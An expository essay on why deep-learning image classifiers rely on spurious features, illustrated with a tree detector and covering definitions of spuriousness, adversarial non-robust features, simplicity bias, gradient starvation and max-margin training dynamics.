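# Opaque deep learning classifiers and the correction of errors whose basis is unknown

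## How a classifier learns to recognise a tree, and the argument about its hidden errors

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as tree or no tree, or one of a thousand kinds of object. Li and Adeli (2023) point out in *Lecture 2* of a Stanford course on computer vision that a programmer can write down the steps for sorting a list of numbers but has no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat. Deep learning, which became the dominant approach in the 2010s, uses a network of many simple computing units that learns its own procedure from examples. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, date the breakthrough in object recognition to the 2012 ImageNet competition, where a deep network trained on more than a million labelled images almost halved the error rate on a thousand classes.

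The people who build such a network choose the examples and check the answers, but they do not choose which features of a photograph the answers depend on, and they may never find out. A tree detector could give correct answers for years by relying on something that merely appears alongside trees. This kind of error is often called Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was following its questioner's posture. Some argue that people sometimes cannot find and repair these errors before they cause an action, but this is disputed.

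### Training a tree detector

Suppose a team building a tree detector collects photographs and labels each one "tree" or "no tree". Most of the tree pictures come from summer walks, so most show green foliage against sky. A computer stores each picture as a row of numbers, 120,000 of them for a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels.

The network turns those numbers into a score for each class by passing them through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function to it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of the field, compare the weights to knobs that define the relation between input and output, and say a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them. They write that units in the first layer typically come to respond to edges, units in the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to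 combinations that match parts of familiar objects. These responses are learned in training rather than designed by engineers.

The team trains the network by repeatedly feeding it small batches of photographs, measuring how far its scores are from the labels, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This error is called the loss, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much it would change if any given weight increased slightly.

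The formula for one such correction is worth writing out, because the argument below starts from it. Let $h_j$ be the activity of unit $j$ in the last layer before the output, and $w_j$ the weight that connects it to the tree score. The score is $y = f(z)$ with $z = \sum_j w_j h_j$, where $f$ is a function that rises with $z$. The label $t$ is 1 for a tree and 0 otherwise. With the loss $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, which LeCun and colleagues use as their example, the chain rule gives

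$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_j} = (y-t)\, f'(z)\, h_j$$

and the correction moves $w_j$ a small step the opposite way. Take a photograph of a tree that gets a score of 0.6. Then $y - t$ is $-0.4$, and every weight from an active unit goes up in proportion to that unit's activity. If one unit responds to branching with an activity of 0.5, and another responds to green against sky with an activity of 0.9, the weight for green gets an increase 1.8 times as large. The formula contains the size of the error and the activity of the unit. It contains no term for whether the thing the unit responds to has anything to do with being a tree.

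The team repeats this over many batches until the average loss stops falling. Then it turns to a test set: photographs from the same pile, picked at random at the start and kept out of training. A network that had merely memorised its training pictures would do badly on these, and catching that failure is what a held-out test is for. Because the split is random, the two sets resemble each other in everything except which individual pictures they contain. (The technical phrase is that the test set is independent and identically distributed with the training set, or i.i.d.)

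Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules that a network might learn by how well they generalise. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also pass an i.i.d. test, and only some of those keep working on data that differ systematically from the training set. They call a rule a shortcut if it passes the i.i.d. test but fails on such different data.

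### Two questions the photographs do not settle

What would the finished detector do with a bare winter tree, or with a green net hung against the sky?

To answer, the team would need to know which features the detector uses. A feature is a property of the input that a classifier's answer can depend on, such as branching shape, green against sky, or the brightness of the bottom row of pixels. The basis of a classifier's answers is the set of features they actually depend on, together with how it weighs them. A core feature, such as branching shape for trees, is part of what users mean by the category. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of that meaning. Green against sky is spurious because a tree that has lost its leaves in winter is still a tree. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction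 for images in general, between semantically meaningful attributes and incidental ones that correlate with the task.

A toy detector with two features shows why the photographs leave both questions open. Each feature has the value 1 when a picture has it and 0 when it does not, and the detector outputs "tree" when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. The four detectors below differ only in their weights.

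| Detector | Weight on branching | Weight on green against sky | Leafy tree | Neither feature | Bare winter tree | Green net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shape | 0.7 | 0.3 | tree | no tree | tree | no tree |
| Mostly green | 0.3 | 0.7 | tree | no tree | no tree | tree |
| Either will do | 0.6 | 0.6 | tree | no tree | tree | tree |
| Needs both | 0.4 | 0.4 | tree | no tree | no tree | no tree |

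If the team's pictures show only leafy trees and scenes with neither feature, all four detectors get every picture right, in training and in the test. Between them, they give all four possible pairs of answers for the winter tree and the net. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar toy example, in which a rule could separate stars from moons by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position in the frame.

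The winter tree and the net are conflict cases: inputs on which the spurious feature and the core feature point to different classes. Real collections usually contain a few. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a way to count them. Each picture gets, besides its true class $y$, a second label $b$ for the class that the spurious feature points to, and the rate of conflict cases in training is

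$$\rho = 1 - P(y = b).$$

If 100 of the team's 10,000 photographs show bare trees, green nets and the like, then $\rho$ is 0.01, and a detector that relied on green alone would be right 99% of the time.

The detector's 99% score holds only while the pictures it meets in use are like those used for training and testing. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and a change of seasons is enough to cause one. In the same paper's formal set-up, $y$ and $b$ go together in training but are independent at test time. If half the pictures then show trees and half show green against sky, the detector is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

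Not everyone draws the line around "spurious" in the same place. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and sets two conditions:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

Under this definition, a spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none during deployment. Taken strictly, this excludes the tree detector. If branching shape determines the label of every training picture, greenness adds no information, yet a detector may still rely on it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* concentrates on this situation, in which the core feature is perfectly informative and the spurious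 one is not. The looser definition, under which a spurious feature predicts the label in training without belonging to the category, covers this situation as well as the cases that meet the strict definition.

The class boundary is the set of inputs at which a detector's answer changes from one class to another. Suppose someone edits a picture of an oak in full leaf, deleting the leaves one by one, so that greenness falls from 1 to 0 while the branching stays the same. The mostly-shape detector still answers "tree" when all the leaves are gone. The mostly-green detector switches to "no tree" when greenness falls below about 0.29, because $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.29$ is roughly 0.5, and the picture at which it switches lies on its class boundary. Anyone can work this out on paper when there are only two features, but nobody can draw a real boundary, which runs through a space with 120,000 dimensions,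 one for each number in the photograph.

The worry concerns unknown limits, because people can plan around limits they know about. A hand-written detector that counted green pixels would also fail in a leafless wood, but its programmer could predict this in June and tell people not to use it in winter. Likewise, a detector that works only in daylight is a good tool for anyone who knows that about it.

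### The argument

The argument below is a reconstruction. Its parts appear separately, in different words and for different purposes, and presenting them in order makes it easier to see what each must establish.

1. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to the category.
2. Nobody can read off the trained network which features it uses.
3. Tests on data like the training data cannot tell a core feature from its usual companion.
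4. Nobody can aim a repair, or confirm it, without knowing the basis of the error.

Therefore some errors will first come to notice as actions.

The claim about what training rewards is close to a remark by Geirhos and colleagues, that this kind of learning picks "any feature that is sufficient to reliably discriminate on a given dataset". "Any feature" should be narrowed to "any feature that this network is able to compute". Part of the claim is conceptual, since it follows from the formula for the loss. But the loss could be the same whether a network uses branching or greenness, and networks might still nearly always learn to use branching for some other reason. Which feature they use is an empirical question, and the premise matters to the argument only if they sometimes use greenness.

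That nobody can read off the features is an empirical claim about current methods, and a good enough method of inspection would make it false. This condition is called opacity, meaning that people with full access to a network still cannot say why it gives the answers it gives. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of the networks produce it. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave Scientific American an example of what opacity might hide. A network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women later developed breast cancer, could have picked up markers that predict cancer and that no doctor knows about. Those markers might be genuine signs of disease, so an unknown basis need not be a bad one, but from the outside a discovery and a spurious feature may look the same.

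The premise about testing is conceptual in its strict form. If the test set contains no conflict cases, a detector that goes by shape and one that goes by green give identical answers to every picture in it, so no scoring method can separate them. But at a conflict rate of 0.01, a test set of 2,000 pictures would contain about 20 conflict cases, and anyone who looked at those separately would see the difference at once. How close real test sets come to the strict case, and whether anyone checks the conflict cases separately, are empirical questions.

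The premise about repair is a stronger version of a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thought that errors people make seem easier to correct than errors from a completely opaque labelling process. The premise is the much bolder claim that errors from such a process cannot be corrected. As worded, it is a conceptual claim about what it takes to target a correction and to know that it has worked.

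Suppose the team learns that its detector misses bare trees, adds 500 photographs of them and trains it again. The detector now labels bare trees correctly. It may have switched to using branching shape, or it may have learned another feature that often appears with trees, such as thin grey lines against sky, in which case it will label a wire fence a tree. The team cannot tell which happened from the new score on bare trees. Still, the claim that an error cannot be corrected unless its basis is known is more open to refutation than the claim that knowing the basis makes correction easier, because a single repair that demonstrably worked without anyone knowing the basis would refute it.

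The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. If a detector may rely on something that usually accompanies trees, and neither inspection nor testing reveals this, the error stays hidden until a conflict case arises. The argument therefore needs such cases to occur in use. *Deep Learning for AI* makes that plausible, since it calls the assumption that test cases come from the training distribution unrealistic in a world that people and other agents keep changing. The argument also needs something to act on the detector's output before a person has checked it. A botanist reading the output on a screen would first see the error as a wrong word, whereas a drone that steers around whatever the detector labels a tree would first reveal it by flying into the bare branches of an oak.

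The premise about repair helps explain how another collision could happen, but the argument doesn't need it to explain the first. If the team cannot tell whether its fix has reached the cause, an error with the same basis may recur on a different input, and people may again discover it only when the system acts on it.

The conclusion also uses the word "some", so a single such error in one detector would make it true. The argument is interesting only if we have an idea of how many errors escape every check that people could reasonably have made beforehand, and how much harm those errors do when they surface.

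## What makes an association the wrong one

Counting such errors requires a rule for telling a wrong association from a useful one. This is easy for the tree detector, because everyone agrees that a bare oak is a tree. But real datasets contain thousands of features that nobody has thought about before, and the researchers who search them have defined "spurious" differently, so the same feature can be spurious under one definition but not another.

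### Three definitions

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears on every X-ray of a young child, a network that estimates age can use it. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes expertise in the field.

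Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, study text classifiers and start from a formula that needs no expert. A label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ form a spurious correlation if

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y = y),$$

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In one set of sentence pairs, for example, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A trained classifier may ignore many such attributes, so they treat its reliance on them as a separate question.

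Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, call a feature spurious if the model relies on it but it rarely accompanies the class "in the unbiased environment". They call it causal if the model relies on it and it often accompanies the class. No collection of photographs from the unbiased environment exists, so they pool pictures of the class from three public datasets.

The table applies these definitions to seven features. It assumes that each feature predicts its class in training and that the classifier relies on it.

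| Feature | Adebayo and colleagues | Ravuru and Srivastava | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching shape of a tree | not spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| Sky behind a tree | an expert must decide | spurious | not spurious |
| Leaf texture | not spurious | spurious | not spurious if most pooled trees have leaves |
| Bird feeder beside a hummingbird | an expert must decide | spurious | spurious |
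| Grass around a cow | an expert must decide | spurious | not spurious |
| Blossom on a tree | not spurious | spurious | spurious |
| Missing green, as a sign of "no tree" | probably not spurious | spurious | no verdict |

The column for Ravuru and Srivastava is uniform because their formula describes any association, including the one between trees and branches. The formula is a first filter, and they need further steps to separate the core features from the rest.

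Sky is harder to classify under the other two definitions. Trees stand outdoors and people point cameras up at them, so sky is connected to how the pictures arise if the photographer's habits count as part of the process, though a botanist might say they don't. Under the definition of Chen and colleagues, sky would count as causal because it accompanies trees in almost any collection, even though a tree photographed against a brick wall is still a tree.

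Leaf texture belongs to trees as much as their shape does, so the usual objection to classifying by texture can't be that texture isn't part of the object. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give the example of a hairless cat that a network may mistake for an elephant because their skin looks alike. The skin is a real property of the cat, but the network seems to give it too much weight compared with shape. That judgment relies on the fact that people mostly go by shape, and none of the three definitions mentions people.

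The bird feeder shows that two of the definitions measure different things. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures and part of one in another 15%. In the training set, such feeders appear with no other class. A training picture with one is therefore always labelled hummingbird, although most hummingbird pictures show no feeder. Ravuru and Srivastava's formula uses the probability of the label given the feature, while Chen and colleagues look at how often the feature appears in pictures of the class. Their measure would therefore also count blossom as spurious, because few tree pictures show it, even though it is part of a tree. The feeder may also have a meaningful connection to the class, because people hang feeders to attract hummingbirds, so the feeder may be the reason the bird is in the picture.

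Neuhaus and colleagues do not object to classifiers using context, since people use it too. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class on its own, as when a network labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". A person may guess that a blur beside a feeder is a hummingbird, but would not make that mistake with an empty feeder. This test is an improvement because it concerns how a classifier weighs a feature, but it misses the opposite failure. Neuhaus and colleagues also mention a cow on a beach that classifiers fail to recognise because there is no grass. If grass alone does not trigger the answer "cow", it counts as harmless under this test, even though classifiers miss the cow without it.

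The winter tree is the same kind of case, because the missing green makes the detector output "no tree". Ravuru and Srivastava's formula covers absences automatically, because a label's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities with and without the attribute. An attribute that raises the probability when present must therefore lower it when absent. Chen and colleagues count pictures in which the internal units for a feature and for the class are active together, but missing grass activates no unit unless the network has one for its absence. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance by adding the suspect signal to pictures that lack it, which works for a tag but not for an absence, since that would require removing something from the picture.

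### Errors of other kinds

A detector's answer about a tree can be counted as an error for reasons unrelated to spurious features. If someone mislabels an oak as "no tree", a detector that goes by branching will be marked wrong for a correct answer. Neuhaus and colleagues note that ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", a fault that no choice of features could fix. The tree detector can fail in winter even if every training label is correct.

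A random error has no basis that would make it recur. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with an apparent link between the moon's phase and air pollution, which a new sample corrects. Statisticians also call such a coincidence spurious, but a held-out test will usually expose it, as it does memorising. A classifier that relies on the difference between green and sky passes the same test.

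A classifier can treat a group unfairly by relying on a stable association as well as on a spurious feature. Bell and Wang point out that much online abuse mentions minority groups, so a filter that treats those mentions as a sign of abuse is using a correlation that holds outside the training data. It will still block harmless posts by and about members of those groups. They also describe a dataset of celebrity faces in which 95% of the pictures of blond people show women. A hair-colour classifier trained on it tends to use gender as a cue. Researchers call this cue spurious, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm here.

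### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some features predict the label well but are invisible to people. Researchers discovered them through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Many researchers had thought adversarial examples were a quirk of the networks or a result of overfitting to noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work because they change patterns that do predict the label.

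They treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives each picture $x$ a number, and write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if, for some positive $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho,$$

and it is robustly useful if, for some positive $\gamma$, it stays useful under the worst alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

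A non-robust feature is useful but loses its link to the label under such alterations.

To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each training picture, altered the picture imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new classifier on them and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Traces of visible features might explain a little of this, but in a second version each original class had a fixed new class instead of a random one, so that any visible features pointed to the wrong class. The classifier trained on that version still got 43.7% right.

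This is good evidence that invisible patterns carry information about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights instead of a pattern in the data.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that the patterns are not noise, but argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that they could be artefacts produced by the method of observation rather than real properties of the objects. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light source is, but its form depends on the lens as much as on the light. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where flickering sunlight gave him migraine auras. He had them nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted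 that he was in the forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

He allows that a pattern people cannot see may be real rather than an artefact, since some birds see real colour contrasts in plumage that people cannot. He wants a theory of how artefacts arise in deep learning. In the meantime, he suggests testing whether different methods find the same feature and whether intervening on the feature changes anything else.

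Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran an experiment close to the first test. They built one set of pictures that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones, and trained networks on them in several ways. Earlier work using labels had found the two sets almost equally useful, with accuracies of 0.854 and 0.823 on CIFAR-10. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels to match altered versions of the same picture. With this method, the robust set gave 79% of the accuracy obtained from the original pictures, and the non-robust set gave 43%. This counts against treating the non-robust features as ordinary properties of the objects. But the researchers had extracted those features with networks trained on labels, so the result may be weak evidence about other invisible patterns.

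Being non-robust is different from being spurious, whether or not these patterns are artefacts. Green against sky is robust because no imperceptible change will remove it, but it is a spurious sign of trees because the link breaks when the season changes. An invisible pattern might accompany trees in every season and stop indicating them only when someone tampers with the picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are entangled with visible ones from those that are accidents of a dataset, and the accidental ones would also be spurious.

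### Does "wrong" depend on the use?

Suppose a city uses the tree detector to map where pedestrians can find shade in July. A green net gives plenty of shade, while a dead oak gives hardly any. For this map, green against sky is therefore the core feature and branching is just a feature that usually appears with it, even though the weights and the photographs are the same as before.

Bell and Wang argue that a correlation is spurious only relative to what someone wants from the model. They surveyed 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation was that it would not generalise (126 papers). Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (104), socially harmful (80) or unlike what a person would use (53). Each objection requires a further decision. Objecting that a correlation will not generalise, for instance,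 means deciding which collections of pictures matter, because no correlation holds in every possible collection. The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* makes this decision explicit, since one of its two conditions refers to the data met in deployment.

The causal definition seems to identify wrong associations without reference to anyone's purposes. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts with the statistical meaning of "spurious", a correlation that is coincidental or due to some outside variable. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) calls an attribute spurious if it correlates with the label in training but is not causally related to the task. On a common view, one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. For example, sticking a hospital tag on an X-ray does not change the patient's age, whatever the X-ray is for.

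The tag is an easy case, though. Painting over the branches in a photograph does not remove the actual tree, so by this test branching is no more a cause than sky is. If we instead ask what the tree causes in the picture, branching passes, but so does the color green in summer. We could also define the label as whatever an annotator would write on seeing the edited picture, but the answer would then depend on the annotator's instructions, which differ between a botanist's survey and a map of shade.

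Bell and Wang add a case in which an association is clearly not causal, but knowing this does not help decide whether a model is wrong to use it. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link between them is stable, so a model that predicted tidal range from moonlight might do fairly well.

A defender of the causal view could take the true label as given. Li, Gai and Zhang do this in their formal definition, where a core feature has the same value in two pictures exactly when the pictures have the same true label. This makes the definition precise, but it hides the choice between "tree" and "shade" in the true label. It also makes shortcuts very common. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that, if a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut in their sense, including one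 whose mistakes are random.

Whether an association is wrong depends on what the classifier is used for, but once that use is specified, it is a question of fact. If a team has specified that its detector must find trees in a particular wood all year round, the team can be mistaken about whether green still indicates a tree there in January.

This limits what an automatic detector of spurious features can do. A program can find associations in the training data, and it can edit pictures to see which features a classifier relies on. These edits show what causes the classifier's answers, but not what causes the labels. A detector built on the causal definition would also need experiments on the world or knowledge of how the world works, which a fixed set of photographs can't provide.

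If wrongness depends on use, someone has to specify the use to the program, and existing methods do this indirectly. Ravuru and Srivastava ask a language model for patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task, so their request supplies the task's meaning. They can also discard patterns that cover most of a class, because these are probably part of its definition. That filter would remove branching from the list of possibly wrong associations, but if 99% of the training trees are green, it could remove green as well. In Chen and colleagues' method, the pooled pictures represent the use, so a pool of summer trees would also lead the method to accept green.

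The other option is to ask people. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), paid annotators marked individual features of a class as core or spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues had one researcher look through candidate features for all thousand ImageNet classes, which took about 45 seconds a class, or some 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, they had 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Judging a feature is evidently quick when a person can see what it is. To get recognisable pictures of the features, however, the team had to use a network trained to resist adversarial alterations. An ordinary network would have produced images that look like noise, which nobody could judge as core or spurious.

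## Why training settles on spurious features

Suppose the detector must find trees in every season, so branching is the core feature and green against sky is spurious. Both predict the label in the team's photographs, and the formula for a single correction has no term that favours either, so it leaves open which one training will end up using. In a detector with only two weights, the answer is simple enough to work out by hand.

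### A detector with two weights

Suppose every input is $y \times (1, 3)$, where $y$ is $+1$ for a tree and $-1$ for anything else. The first number measures branching and the second measures greenness. Either alone is enough to label every input correctly, but greenness is the stronger signal because its values are three times as large. The detector computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with no constant term, and classifies the input as a tree if the score is positive.

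The score multiplied by $y$ is called the margin, and it is positive when the answer is right. Here it equals $w_1 + 3w_2$ for every training example. Many pairs of weights give a margin of at least 1, and the smallest pair, measured by the sum of squares, solves

$$\min\; w_1^2 + w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + 3w_2 \geq 1.$$

The shortest path from the origin to the line $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ meets it at a right angle, so it runs in the direction $(1, 3)$ and ends at the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$. The table compares these weights with two alternatives, using the scores each detector gives to trees.

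| Weights | Sum of squares | Ordinary tree (1, 3) | Greenness absent (1, 0) | Greenness conflicts (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching only (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greenness only (0, 0.333) | 0.111 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Smallest (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

With the smallest weights, branching contributes 0.1 to an ordinary tree's score and greenness contributes 0.9. If greenness is absent, the score falls to 0.1, which is just enough for the detector to recognize the tree. If greenness points the other way, the score is −0.8 and the detector misses the tree. Using branching alone would get all three trees right, but the sum of the squared weights would be ten times as large.

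The loss does not penalise large weights, but *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections, still tends towards the direction of the small weights. A common loss for classifiers is the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. With this loss, each correction adds to the weights a multiple of $yx$ for every example, and the multiplier $1/(1+e^{m})$ shrinks as the margin grows. In the toy example, $yx$ is always $(1, 3)$, so a detector that starts with both weights at zero keeps them in the ratio 1 to 3 from the first step. The weights never stop growing, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. But multiplying both by the same positive number changes no answer, so only their ratio matters.

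In real data, the examples pull in different directions. Once the detector gets them all right, the multipliers shrink exponentially with the margins, and the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of each correction. The weights end up pointing in a direction built from those examples alone, as the smallest weights with a margin of 1 also do. For any dataset that a linear rule can separate, the weights after $t$ steps are

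$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the smallest solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$. The logarithm means that the weights approach this direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, changes the tendency.

Their theorem applies to linear models. *Position* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In their experiments with small image datasets, the margin kept growing after the networks had classified every training image correctly, as the theory predicts.

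The toy example also shows that "stronger" has to mean larger in value. Greenness contributes nine times as much to the score as branching because its values are three times as large, although the two are equally reliable in training. If greenness were 0.3 instead of 3, the smallest weights would be about 0.92 for branching and 0.28 for greenness, and the detector would get the conflict case right. Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Training may reward every feature that predicts the label, but how much it rewards each one depends on how large that feature is inside the detector.

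### Simple features and starved ones

The detector in the toy example receives greenness and branching as numbers, but a network receives pixels and has to learn to compute both features before it can weigh them. Greenness looks much easier to compute, since something close to a count of colours would be enough, while branching depends on how lines in different parts of the picture join up.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks favor simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that makes the best use of it. In one experiment, every picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and every picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. They trained four standard networks on these pictures, and all four scored 100%. When the researchers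 shuffled the vehicles at random, the scores hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, the networks did no better than guessing. The networks had not used the vehicles, although one of the same designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was given only the vehicles.

This is more extreme than the toy model, which gives branching a tenth of the score and still works without greenness. It also seems to contradict the max-margin account, because a detector that used both halves of the picture would have a larger margin. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) suggests a way to reconcile the two. The theory concerns margins among the network's internal activities, which can be large even when the margin among the pixels is small.

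The preference for simple features can reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues generated data with one simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels and many complex features that could each predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Premise 1 therefore does not mean that training finds the best predictor.

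Whether ordinary photographs behave like this is less certain. The idea that spurious features tend to be the simple ones is a hypothesis in the same paper, and the glued pictures are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had relied on such semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. It isn't obvious, for example, how many straight pieces a boundary based on branching needs. A preference for simplicity can also do harm when there is no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even when data are balanced, networks can do worse on one group than another only because that group's pictures are more complex to the model.

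A second mechanism helps explain why networks ignore the complex feature even though they could learn it too. The correction to a weight is proportional to the remaining error, $y - t$ in the earlier formula. Suppose the network learns greenness first. While a tree's score is 0.6, the error is 0.4, and the weight on a half-formed branching unit still gets a useful correction. Once greenness alone has raised the score to 0.99, the error is 0.01, which leaves the network almost nothing to learn branching from. With the logistic loss, which removes the factor $f'(z)$, the correction is then a fortieth of what it was.

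*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and demonstrated it with photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers made the dogs brighter and the cats darker, then trained a standard network on the altered pictures. Tests on unaltered pictures showed that the network had learned to use brightness alone.

The 2020 paper gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

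$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger leaves the network less responsive to $j$. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when some examples contain both. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights, which real networks do only approximately. The paper illustrates the effect with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that has learned to read the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it has no reason to learn chess.

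However, gradient starvation is often useful because ignoring weak features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set, provided the strong feature remains reliable after deployment. The preference for simple features is also a common explanation of why networks with millions of weights generalise, so a training method that removed this preference might make the tree detector less accurate in July.

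### Why a few conflict cases may not be enough

So far, the toy's training data have contained no conflict cases. Adding one, the input $y \times (1, -3)$, introduces the condition $w_1 - 3w_2 \geq 1$. Together with the original condition, this forces $w_1$ to be at least 1. The smallest weights are then $(1, 0)$, so greenness has no effect on the classification. By this reasoning, a single photograph of a bare tree among 10,000 would be enough, and the team has 100 conflict cases.

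Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from this puzzle, since classifiers trained on data with such cases still rely on backgrounds. Part of the answer is time. Write $c$ for what the core feature contributes to the margin and $s$ for what the spurious one contributes, and let a share $p$ of the examples be ordinary ones, with margin $c + s$. The rest are conflict cases, with margin $c - s$. Under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss, ordinary examples push $s$ up in proportion to $p\,e^{-(c+s)}$, and conflict cases push it down in proportion to $(1-p)\,e^{-(c-s)}$. The two cancel when

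$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 1% conflict cases, the weight on greenness, $s$, settles at about 2.3. The detector comes to favour branching only because the weight on branching, $c$, keeps growing logarithmically. The detector gets conflict cases wrong until $c$ passes 2.3, and if greenness were twice as strong in use as in training, $c$ would have to pass 4.6.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved a similar result for a wider class of linear problems and checked the effect in networks. They made two copies of a set of pictures and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the pictures in the first copy until they outnumbered those in the second by ten to one. Networks trained on this unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. Duplicating pictures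 does not change which weights are the smallest that fit the data, so the difference had to come from the course of training.

The other part of the answer is that real trees vary. A detector needs larger weights to separate 10,000 varied trees and non-trees by branching than to separate 100 of them. It can therefore keep its weights small by using greenness for the 9,900 ordinary pictures and just enough branching to correct the 100 conflict cases. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the conflict cases by the core feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole set that way. For a spurious feature with values $\pm 1$, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the smallest solution satisfies

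$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

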